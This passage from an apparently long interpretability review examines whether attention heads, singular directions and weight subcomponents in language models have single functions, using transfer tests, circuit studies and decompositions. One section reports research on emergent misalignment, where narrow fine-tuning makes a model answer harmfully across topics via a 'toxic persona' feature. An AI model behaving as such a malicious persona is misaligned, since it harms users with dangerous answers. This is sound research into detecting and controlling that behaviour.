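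How specific a component looks also depends on the tasks used for comparison. Heads for maths are likely to look specific when compared on questions about everyday situations, but they might look less specific on tasks that also involve numbers, such as comparing dates or reading a table of prices.

The studies also measure different things. Some identify heads that the model needs, some identify heads that make information easier for a classifier to find, and others identify heads that would help if they attended elsewhere. There is no reason to expect these measures to identify the same heads.

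How much of a model is specialised remains in dispute. Five heads for each of four capabilities would make up at most 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, or about 2%. The experiments provide little evidence about what the other 98% do.

Researchers could narrow this down by combining the two approaches. They could remove the five heads for each capability, test the model on all the other capabilities, and calculate the specificity gap with the MLP blocks intact. A second test that includes the universal heads would show how much the result depends on leaving them out.

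### Shared components with one function

As Bergeron's distinction between a brain region's working and its uses suggests, a component that serves many capabilities could still have only one function.

Li and Subramani found a possible example among the 17 components that all six circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose role they did not analyse. One of the three attention heads sends 7.9 times as much attention to the beginning-of-text token as to the rest of the prompt. If it does this on every task, it may have a single function that is not specific to addition or science questions. Li and Subramani also suggest that models may learn general operations, such as retrieving an item from the context, because these operations are useful for many tasks.

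As with brain scans, the results depend on how researchers group the tasks. If addition and subtraction count as separate capabilities, more attention heads will seem to serve several.

Conversely, a head that serves only one capability could have more than one function. The label "maths head" describes when the model needs the head, but not what the head does. Heads 16.21 and 15.13 account for most of the effect on GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B, and Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues studied them in 2024. In a sum, 16.21 tends to attend to the first number and 15.13 to the second.

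Those descriptions are more useful than "maths head" because they can be tested on other tasks. Suppose removing head 16.21 also made the model worse at comparing dates. If the head attended to the first date and passed on its value, one description might cover both tasks. If it attended to punctuation and affected the format of the answer, it would probably need a second description.

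## Whether a head's role carries over to new prompts and other models

The claim that head 16.21 of Llama 3.1 8B attends to the first number in a sum applies to every sum, but researchers usually base such claims on one set of prompts in one model. Several recent studies test how widely these claims hold by keeping the task or role fixed and changing the prompt or the model. Some of their results concern what a head does, while others concern only the reliability of the methods used to identify heads.

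### A transfer test for role claims

Researchers often assign a head a role because removing it harms a behaviour, its activity encodes information about the task, and restoring its activity repairs the harm. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, also tested whether a head's activity can carry the computation into another prompt.

Suppose we ask a model for the time three hours after 5:00 in one prompt and three hours before 5:00 in another. If a head's activity on the first prompt causes the rest of the model to add, copying that activity into the model's run on the second prompt should push the answer from 2:00 towards 8:00.

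Quirke studied versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They answered five kinds of question, about arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties of numbers (such as being odd or prime), dates and clock times. The test had four steps:

1. Quirke set each head's output to zero and chose the heads whose removal harmed one kind of question much more than any other. With factual questions included for comparison, this gave a clearly selective set of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question.
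2. A simple classifier tried to tell from the activity of the chosen heads which kind of question the model was answering. It was right 76% to 93% of the time.
3. After removing a head, Quirke restored its normal activity only on the tokens of the question, or only on the tokens of the answer. A head that selects the operation should matter while the model reads the question.
4. Quirke moved the head's activity from one prompt (the source) into another (the target) that used the same template but asked for the opposite operation.

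Inserting new activity can change an answer for many reasons, so the fourth step needs controls. Quirke also inserted activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and from one with the same answer but a different operation. To check the method, Quirke gave some targets their own activity back. To pass, a head had to move the model towards the source's operation more than the controls did, and change which answer the model ranked first.

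Quirke reports eight candidates, six single heads and two sets of five heads, that passed the first three steps by acting on the question. None passed the fourth step. The table shows the single heads.

| Model and questions | Head | Harm repaired | Change in log-probability of the source's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 | A control rose more (+1.338) |
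| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 | Controls moved about as much |

The Qwen head seems to carry a good deal of information about the source prompt, but there is no evidence that this includes an instruction to add. Activity from an addition prompt made the source's answer about 3.4 times as probable, while activity from a control prompt that asked for the same operation as the target made its source's answer about 3.8 times as probable. Without the control, the first increase could be mistaken for a transfer of addition.

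All eight candidates failed, but this is limited evidence for a general conclusion. The candidates come from five of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and Quirke ran the full test in only about eight of the 15. Each kind of question had just 25 prompts with fixed templates.

### What a failed transfer shows

A failed transfer would be strong evidence that a head doesn't carry an operation if the test reliably detected heads that do. Quirke checked this in two ways, with mixed results. In the first, a function vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. The second check used three small models trained to add and subtract. In one, adding a direction switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random direction. In the other two, the signal was too weak to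 test.

The method can detect some states that carry an operation, but nobody has shown that it can detect one in an attention head when the prompt specifies a different operation. In the clock example, the target prompt still contains the word "before". Other heads can read that word and pass it on, so changing one head may not be enough to change the operation, even if that head normally helps to select it.

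The test also moves a head's output, whereas many proposed functions are rules for turning inputs into outputs. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small would probably fail a similar test and still be a copy suppressor. Its output after "All's fair in love and" lowers the score of "love", and moving that output into another sentence would lower the score of "love" there too, whatever that sentence had led the model to predict. A failure is therefore evidence against the claim that a head's activity holds a reusable instruction, but the head may still have a single function of another kind.

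Two of Quirke's other results concern only the methods. Heads picked at random from the same layers encoded the kind of question about as well as the chosen heads, so we learn little about a head from being able to read the task from its activity. Qwen's top "maths" head, 23.12, looked selective when Quirke measured the score of the right answer, but when Quirke counted wrong answers, removing the head harmed 9% of maths prompts and 10% of prompts of another kind, mostly questions about times.

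### Circuits for single prompts

Quirke changed the operation and kept the wording almost the same. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead varied the wording of a single task, the one with Mary and John, in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt using ACC++, a method that looks for why a head attends to a particular token.

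ACC++ splits a head's attention score into a sum over pairs of directions:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(x_q^\top u_i)(v_i^\top x_k)$$

As in feature attribution, $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream at the two positions. Each pair $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a channel through which earlier components can influence the head, and $\sigma_i$ is the channel's strength. A "signal" is what one earlier component writes into one channel. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the head stops attending to the token, then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals.

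The resulting circuits formed clusters, which depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of finding the right name. Similarly, they found that the models reused components across four languages, but that the signals were often specific to one language. Circuits for related languages were more alike.

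These results bear on individual heads. The earlier example of a name mover that keeps its role while its signals change comes from them. "Copies the name it attends to" describes what such a head writes in every prompt, but does not predict where it attends. To predict that, researchers would need either one rule that covers all the signals or a separate rule for each cluster.

We don't yet know which they need, because the meaning of many signals is unclear. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then checked whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than random texts. The description fitted those texts better for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another.

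### Phantom specialization

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a test of that kind that varied how common the tokens were instead of how the prompt was worded. Each prompt contained five tokens, a sixth token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and the model had to repeat the sixth. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. Three samples for each of these five conditions, in each of five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

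The circuits in this study are sets of connections between components. The researchers found them by removing connections one at a time, as long as each removal changed the model's output very little.

The models initially seemed to handle rare and common tokens differently. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and circuits for rarer tokens were larger in four of the five models. In the largest model, only 27% of the connections on average appeared in all five conditions.

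The researchers then took the connections shared by all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved. If the added connections were specialised for rare tokens, they should have helped much less with common ones. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but the connections that distinguish them help almost equally in every condition.

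Circuits differed even across three samples from the same frequency band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own.

A difference in structure doesn't always mean a difference in function, because a model can have several routes to the same result. A method that removes connections one at a time has to keep one of these routes, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps.

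### Interchange interventions

The researchers also used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, to test whether an internal state has the same role in two runs. Suppose a prompt of rare tokens should end in "quill" and a prompt of common tokens should end in "house". The researchers copy the residual stream at the last position of the common-token run into the rare-token run. If the model represents the answer the same way for both kinds of token, the rare-token run should now output "house".

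In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. Swaps between frequency bands worked about as well as swaps within a band, differing by at most 0.4 percentage points.

However, the swaps worked best in late layers, and in three of the five models they worked best in the last layer. By then a model may have already computed the answer, so a swap could succeed even if the two runs computed their answers differently. The swaps show that the models express the answer in the same form, but the transfer results are better evidence that they also compute it in the same way.

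The researchers checked whether the transfer test could detect real specialisation by training small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or give a memorised one. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the test detected the specialisation in these models.

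This study is mostly about the reliability of a method. If a head appears in the circuit for common tokens but not in the one for rare tokens, that by itself is no reason to think it has a role only for common tokens. However, in the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern had connections in the core shared by every condition, which supports describing them as repeating tokens of any frequency.

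The frequency study's results are compatible with those of Franco and colleagues. Changing the order of the names may change how a model has to find the right one, whereas changing the frequency of the tokens leaves the copying task the same. The frequency study also treated each component as a whole, so it could have missed differences in the signals inside a shared head. It tested only one family of models on two tasks, and the second task, matching verbs to their subjects, gave similar transfer results.

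### Four tasks in three models

Changing the model is a harder test, because another model may solve the task differently. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token, which brings the total used to about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters.

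The four tasks were the one with Mary and John, completing a year so that it is later than one given earlier, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their output with an average, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. The table shows the group of heads that mattered most for each task and how many points accuracy changed when Xu removed that group.

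| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the right name, −18 |
| Later year | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | No group above 1 point | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in a series | "Successor" heads, −38 | "Successor" heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
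| Person's city | Heads attending to the city, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Previous-token heads are the main group in five of the 12 cases, and on the city task, removing them reduced the accuracy of OLMo and OLMoE by about two fifths each. Xu therefore overstates the differences in concluding that no two cases share the same main group of heads with an effect of similar size. But heads selected in the same way clearly can matter in one model and not in another. Removing the heads that attend to the right name in the Mary and John task lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 18 points and raised Pythia's by 7.

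Some effects also depend on the measure used. On the later-year task, removing the heads that attend to the first year hardly changed OLMo's accuracy, but it cut the average gap between the scores of right and wrong years from 5 to about 3.

Xu's most striking case of a misleading name is head 3.5 in Pythia. Successor heads are supposed to attend to the current item and promote the next one. In OLMo and OLMoE, the top heads on Xu's measure put at least 78% of their attention on the current token. Pythia's top "successor head", head 3.5, put 7% there and 91% on the previous token. It scored well because the measure compares attention to the current token with attention to most other tokens, excluding the previous one, and the head put almost no attention on those other tokens.

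This result is more about the measure than about successor heads. Researchers first identified successor heads by what they write, but Xu's measure uses only where a head attends, so it can't show whether head 3.5 promotes the next item. The ablations don't settle the question either. Removing Pythia's top five "successor" heads lowered performance by 38 points, but removing random heads in the same layers lowered it by 21 on average, and sometimes by as much as 73. All five of OLMo's were in the first layer, where removing random heads lowered performance by 58 points on average, compared with 81 for the selected heads.

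The city task provides better evidence about individual heads. Removing the five Pythia heads that Xu selected for it raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token, and Xu suggests that their output interferes with finding the city. One of these four, head 8.5, is also among the five heads whose removal lowered Pythia's score on the later-year task by 69 points. Because those five were removed together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop is due to head 8.5, but this head may well help with one task and hinder the other. As with head 10.7, that would be compatible with a single function, though Xu's results don't show what it would be.

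### When two heads are the same kind of head

To say that a role carries over to another model, researchers need a way to recognise it there. A head's number is no help, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of different models can correspond:

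- They meet the same definition of a function.
- They sit at a similar depth.
- They form at a similar point in training.
- They interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- They occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott treats the first as the minimum standard, and the others as further ways in which a finding might generalise. A finding can generalise in one of these ways but not another, as Trott found for previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The strongest previous-token heads developed at about the same time in all of them, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training and somewhat earlier in larger models, but their position varied much more.

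Trott measured the average share of attention that each head gives to the preceding token, and notes that this evidence is necessary but not sufficient to establish a head's function. For example, Xu found that Pythia and OLMoE both have heads that look like name movers in their attention patterns, but only OLMoE's qualify when judged by their contribution to the task.

The relevant comparison depends on the account of function. On the causal-role account, the Pythia heads are not name movers in this task, though they may contribute to another. On the selected-effect account, they could still be name movers if training selected them for copying names, even though they are unhelpful here. Developing at the same time is weak evidence of such selection, because several kinds of head form at about the same stage.

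Comparing the operations heads perform is more demanding than comparing their attention patterns, and depends less on the task. For example, researchers can apply the weight-based tests for successor heads and copy suppression to each model. Two heads that pass the same test perform the same operation, even if one model relies on it heavily and the other hardly at all. If a description written for one model also predicts the effects of a head in another, on prompts not used to select that head, that would be better evidence of a shared role than a matching attention pattern.

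## Dividing the model into units other than heads

A head whose effects vary may have several functions, or it may be the wrong unit to assign a function to. On the second view, the model has parts with one function each, but researchers miss them because they divide the model into architectural components such as heads.

One of the reply's two claims, that heads mix different operations, has some support across whole models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into kinds, such as attention to the previous token or to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. It excluded "sinks", the positions that receive attention a head doesn't need. In the median head, the most common kind made up less than a quarter of the remaining attention. However, many of the kinds are defined by distance, so the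 attention of a head that always attends to the latest name would be split among several kinds even though the head does one thing.

The other claim is that better units exist and that each would have only one function. To test it, researchers have to find such units and check whether each does.

### A task with a known solution

Nobody knows the correct computation for ordinary text. If a head's attention looks confusing, the head may have several functions, it may do part of a job shared with other heads, or researchers may have chosen their units badly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial data for which theory gives the correct computation.

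The data comes from factored processes, in which several hidden processes run in parallel and together determine each token. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five. Three were copies of Mess3, a process with three hidden states that emits one of three symbols at each step. The other two each emit one of four symbols. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations of symbols had its own token, so the model got no explicit indication that five processes generated the data.

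To predict the next token, the model has to keep an estimate of each process's hidden state. It can update these estimates separately if the matrix describing how a token $x$ changes the overall state is a product of separate matrices, one for each process:

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \dots \otimes T_N^{(x)}$$

Tracking every combination of states would take $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes 10. The trained models used about 10 dimensions and kept the processes in perpendicular subspaces. Early in training, they tended to track the processes separately even on data where this made their predictions worse. These results are some evidence that models divide the world into parts.

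The heads don't have to follow the same division. For a single Mess3 process, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derived how attention should decrease with distance. A token's relevance is multiplied by $\zeta = 1-3x$ for each step back, where $x$ is here the probability of switching to each of the other two states. If $x$ is 0.1, the factor is 0.7, and tokens one, two and three steps back should receive attention in the proportions 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34. The trained model's attention followed this pattern.

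With two processes, the task determines how much each earlier token must contribute to each estimate, but not which head makes that contribution. In the invented example below, with each step back, a token's relevance to process A halves and its relevance to process B falls to a fifth of its previous value. Any attention not shown goes to a start token that contributes nothing.

| Solution | Head | Attention one token back | Attention two tokens back | What the head writes |
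|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Adds to the estimate for A |
| Separate | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Adds to the estimate for B |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.35 | 0.145 | Adds to both estimates |
| Mixed | 2 | 0.15 | 0.105 | Adds to A and subtracts from B |

In the mixed solution, the token one step back contributes 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 to A and 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 to B, as in the separate solution. The totals for the token two steps back also match. But neither mixed head's attention shrinks at either process's rate, so someone examining each head separately would see no recognisable pattern.

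Some processes may need more than one head. If the factor is negative, earlier tokens should alternate between counting for and against a state. Attention weights can't be negative, so the model may have to split this calculation between two heads that write in opposite directions.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that a head may specialise in one process, share one with other heads, or contribute to several. Which of these happens depends on the factors of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

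The study's measure of "effective subspace attention" combines the heads' attention with what their OV circuits write. A simplified version for process $n$ and a token $d$ steps back is

$$E_n(d)=\sum_h A_h(d)\,g_{h,n}$$

where $A_h(d)$ is the attention of head $h$, and $g_{h,n}$ is how strongly, and with which sign, the head writes to the subspace for process $n$. In the example, $E_A(1)$ is 0.50 for both solutions. The measure can therefore recover the pattern that theory predicts when no single head shows it.

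This is good evidence that individual heads can look confusing while the layer as a whole does something simple. But the researchers knew which subspaces to look for because they built the processes themselves. With ordinary text, researchers don't have that knowledge, and most of the difficulty is in finding the right units.

### Singular directions in head 9.6

One way to look for units is to divide each head. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did this for GPT-2 Small, including head 9.6, one of the name movers from the task with Mary and John. Their method has four steps:

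1. Write each part of the model as a matrix. A head has one matrix for its QK circuit and one for its OV circuit.
2. Split the matrix using singular value decomposition: $$W=\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$ Each term has one input direction, one output direction and a strength $\sigma_k$. In a QK matrix, each term instead compares one property of the attending token with one property of the attended token, and adds the result to the attention score.
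3. Multiply each term by a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. Train the masks to keep the new predictions $p_M$ close to the original predictions $p$ while using few terms: $$\mathcal{L}=\text{KL}\left[p\,\|\,p_M\right]+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$
4. Examine the terms with high masks to see which tokens they respond to.

With about 9% of the terms, the model got 70% of the Mary and John prompts right, compared with 79% for the full model. The other 91% were still active. In OV circuits and MLP blocks, the method replaces a masked term's activity with its activity from a similar prompt that has a different answer, so the term can still supply whatever the two prompts have in common, such as their grammar. The result therefore shows that a few terms carry most of the information that distinguishes the prompts.

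Ahmad and colleagues highlight three QK directions in head 9.6:

| Direction | What it responds to | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first token of the text | Over 20 times as strong there as on later tokens |
| 7 | Names, as against actions | +3.52 on average for names, −4.44 for words such as "went" |
| 28 | Names, especially when new | 5.22 for the first "Kevin" in one prompt, 2.07 for the second |

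They conclude that the head performs several independent computations. But all three directions affect where the head attends, and directions 7 and 28 both favour names, so they may be two steps in one operation that finds a name to copy. Direction 1 could provide a position for the head to attend to when there is nothing to copy. The valves and muscle of a heart also do different things, but the heart still has one function. The decomposition helps explain how head 9.6 works, but it doesn't show that "copies names" is the wrong description.

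It is also unclear whether each direction has only one function. Direction 1 behaved the same way on another task, which is some evidence that it has only one. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming singular directions match meaningful operations and haven't fully established what each direction causes.

A singular direction may not have just one function, because singular value decomposition makes all the directions in a matrix perpendicular, whether or not the model's operations are. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that the features a head attends to are probably only nearly perpendicular. If so, each feature is more likely to correspond to a combination of a few singular directions than to exactly one. This would let a head recognise more features than it has directions, but a single direction would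 take part in recognising several features.

Ahmad and colleagues' main causal test used OV directions in other heads that promote words such as "he" or "she". They set the activity of these directions to its average for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she" in prompts about men, but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he" in prompts about women. The second figure rose to 67% when they doubled the strength of the directions, and to 100% at five times the normal strength. The directions can clearly control the pronoun, but the results at high strength are weak evidence of how much they do so in normal use.

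Naming a direction after what it writes can be misleading. One direction in head 11.7 strongly promotes feminine words and has the largest singular value of the gender and number directions that Ahmad and colleagues list. But it is about equally active in prompts about men and women, so it doesn't help the model choose between "he" and "she".

### Splitting the weights across heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers mainly at the company Goodfire decomposed a small language model with four layers of six heads. They treated the query weights of all six heads in a layer as one matrix, and did the same for the keys, values and outputs, so a unit could span several heads.

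They wrote each of the model's 24 weight matrices as a sum of "subcomponents":

$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent has one input direction, $V_c$, and one output direction, $U_c$. Unlike singular directions, these need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Many different sets of subcomponents would add up to the same matrix, so the researchers trained theirs to meet four requirements:

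1. Together they add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any given token.
3. Removing the others, partly or completely and in any combination, barely changes the output.
4. Each one is as simple as possible.

A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, giving it a value $g$ between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply the subcomponent by a number between $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled to anywhere between zero and its full strength. The researchers choose some of these numbers at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that does the most damage.

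The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which the model needs 205 on average at each token. Using all of them raises the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only those needed at each token are kept. The original model had reached that level after about 8% to 12% of its training, so the reduced set leaves out a good deal of what the model learned.

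Many subcomponents are active on recognisable kinds of text; one, for example, responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important, plus one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The subcomponents did about as well on this test as features from transcoders, which are small networks that imitate a model's MLP blocks using sparse features. The test measures whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, but not whether it has a single causal role.

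Attention head 1 of layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so most researchers would call it a previous-token head. Other heads in the layer partly share this function. Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing other query subcomponents had no noticeable effect. The heads seem to share a rule about where to attend but to read mostly different information from those tokens.

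But subcomponent 316 has more than one use. It interacts with key subcomponent 329 to direct attention to recent tokens, and with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. It is important on 97% of tokens. Either the functions belong to pairs of subcomponents, or 316 has a single function so general that it amounts only to attending to earlier tokens. Heads with varied effects raise the same dilemma, which subcomponents were designed to avoid.

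The researchers also edited a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output direction to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with limited effects on other text. This supports the description of the subcomponent, since the edit would have disrupted any other important function it had. However, the researchers deliberately chose an easy case, and lightweight fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

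### The "toxic persona" feature

Even a single learned feature can affect a model's behavior on many topics. One example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on material such as insecure code and incorrect advice, then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the models' features before and after this training.

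A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misaligned behaviour most strongly. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model give fewer. In ordinary training text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

This feature would have dozens of functions if we counted them by topic, but the description "makes the model answer as a malicious character would" covers them all. There are good reasons to think this description is more than a convenient summary. Researchers based it on the texts that activate the feature and tested the feature's effects separately, by strengthening and weakening it, so they did not have to write the description to fit the effects. The description also predicts harmful answers on topics absent from the fine-tuning. Researchers can also use the feature's activity to predict whether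 a fine-tuned model will be misaligned.

The persona description is also more specific than "makes answers worse". A malicious character would give dangerous medical advice but would have no reason to get 18 + 5 wrong. Researchers could test this by strengthening the feature slightly and measuring how much harmful advice and innocent mistakes each increase. Equal increases would be evidence against the persona description.

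This description calls for caution, partly because the researchers selected the feature from many candidates for its effect on misalignment, which made them more likely to find effects that fit. "Character" is also a flexible idea because almost any bad answer is in character for someone, so researchers need to say in advance which answers would count against the description. The study also found several other persona features that influence misaligned behaviour.

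### The regress of ever finer units

If a head with several functions should be split, the same argument applies to its parts. Mathematics sets no limit to this, because any subcomponent can be written as a sum of two others:

$$uv^\top = uv_1^\top + uv_2^\top \quad\text{where}\quad v=v_1+v_2$$

Key subcomponent 218, for example, responds to the word "it". Researchers could look for one part that responds to "it" at the start of a sentence and another that responds to "it" elsewhere, then divide each part by topic.

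*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes an extreme case in which researchers invent a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and is important nowhere else. Every component would have exactly one function, and together they would match the model perfectly on those texts, but they would form a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Having one function is therefore too weak a test of whether a unit reflects how the model works.

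A milder version of this happens in practice. When researchers give a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder more features, it often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones.

The method's defenders answer with the third requirement, that unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, including none at all. If none were removed from the lookup table, the components for other texts would interfere and ruin the output. Similarly, if ten narrow copies replaced one general mechanism, leaving all ten in place would make the output too large. The researchers tested this by giving the method between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents. The number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas for transcoders it grew roughly in proportion to the number supplied.

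This is the best available answer to the regress, but it is incomplete. The divergence between the decomposed model and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search for harmful combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary could exploit accidental interference from parts that the model isn't using. But they don't know how much is enough. The steady count shows that their method stops splitting, but not whether it stops in the right place.

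Defenders can also deny that there is one right place to stop dividing the model. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, researchers can stop when further splitting would not improve the explanation at their chosen level of detail. On this view, a unit can have a function even if it can be divided further, just as cells have functions even though they are made of molecules.

But this answer weakens the original reply. If the right unit depends on the level of detail, being able to split a head doesn't show that the head was the wrong unit. Copy suppression predicts much of what head 10.7 does, and finding several directions inside the head would not change that.

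### Methods that reward simple units

Decomposition methods usually include a penalty for complexity, so the simplicity of the resulting units may come from the method and not the model. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, give an unusually clear example. They tried to replace an attention layer with a wider one made of many simple heads, and considered this penalty for each head:

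$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}<\beta<1$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and a head implements two unrelated rules, each of which needs one QK direction and one OV direction of strength 1. The penalty is $(2\times2)^{0.75}\approx2.8$ if both rules stay in one head and $1+1=2$ if each has its own head, so it favours splitting the head.

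An induction head may also need two directions in each circuit, but both of its QK directions can work with both of its OV directions. The penalty for keeping it whole is again 2.8. Splitting it into two heads, each with both QK directions and one OV direction, raises the penalty to $2\times(2\times1)^{0.75}=3.4$.

This is a sensible way to separate two functions from one function with several parts, but researchers must decide what counts as one function before they look at the model. If the method then produces heads that each follow one rule, that alone is weak evidence that the original model was organised that way. Jermyn and colleagues found some heads of the expected kinds, but the results were messy and they moved on to other methods.

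The fourth requirement in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* creates a similar pressure. For a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens, the penalty is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. This quantity is 666 for one subcomponent that is important on 100 tokens, but totals 567 for two that are important on 50 tokens each. The requirement therefore favors splitting a subcomponent even if both halves do the same thing, unless the split harms the model's output in the tests with subcomponents removed.

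Those tests don't always prevent the decomposition from splitting up a function that covers many kinds of input. A head that copies any word needs many directions, but each subcomponent has only one input direction and one output direction, so the decomposition must divide "copies the token it attends to" among many narrow units. The researchers have a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it because most subcomponents made sense without it. The risk of splitting a function is greatest for heads like the answer-selection head, whose single behaviour, if it has one, may depend on many directions at once.

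Defenders can best respond by judging units on properties that the training did not reward. The training did not reward subcomponents for being rated coherent by a language model, or for letting researchers change emoticons by editing them. Comparing two methods that share the same penalties is also useful.

Jermyn and colleagues divided the attention in an 18-layer model using 100,000 features. One version let each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads, while the other restricted each feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Both versions rewarded simplicity, so that reward alone can't explain the difference. But any extra restriction makes a method worse, and a comparison with another restriction of similar severity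 would show how much of the difference comes from following the boundaries between heads. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

### Mixing that does not come from superposition

Components can mix functions because of superposition or for other reasons. Much of the hope for better units depends on superposition being the cause. If it is the only reason a component looks polysemantic, finding the features' directions should separate the component's meanings.

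The factored-process experiment is the clearest case of a head contributing to several processes without superposition, because the model keeps the processes in perpendicular subspaces. Finding the directions would not give such a head a single function. The number of heads affects the outcome, so a shortage of heads may be part of the cause, but that is different from a shortage of dimensions for features. Luger and colleagues also raised the possibility that the line-width head is polysemantic without superposition.

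Even the smallest units, which are as simple as possible in form, can mix two functions. In some decompositions, the Goodfire researchers saw signs of subcomponents that took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed strongly along the subcomponent's input direction or strongly against it. A related kind of mixing is possible because two computations with different inputs but the same output direction can add up to one subcomponent, as the equation for splitting a subcomponent shows when read from right to left. The researchers added the penalty on frequent use partly to break up such units.

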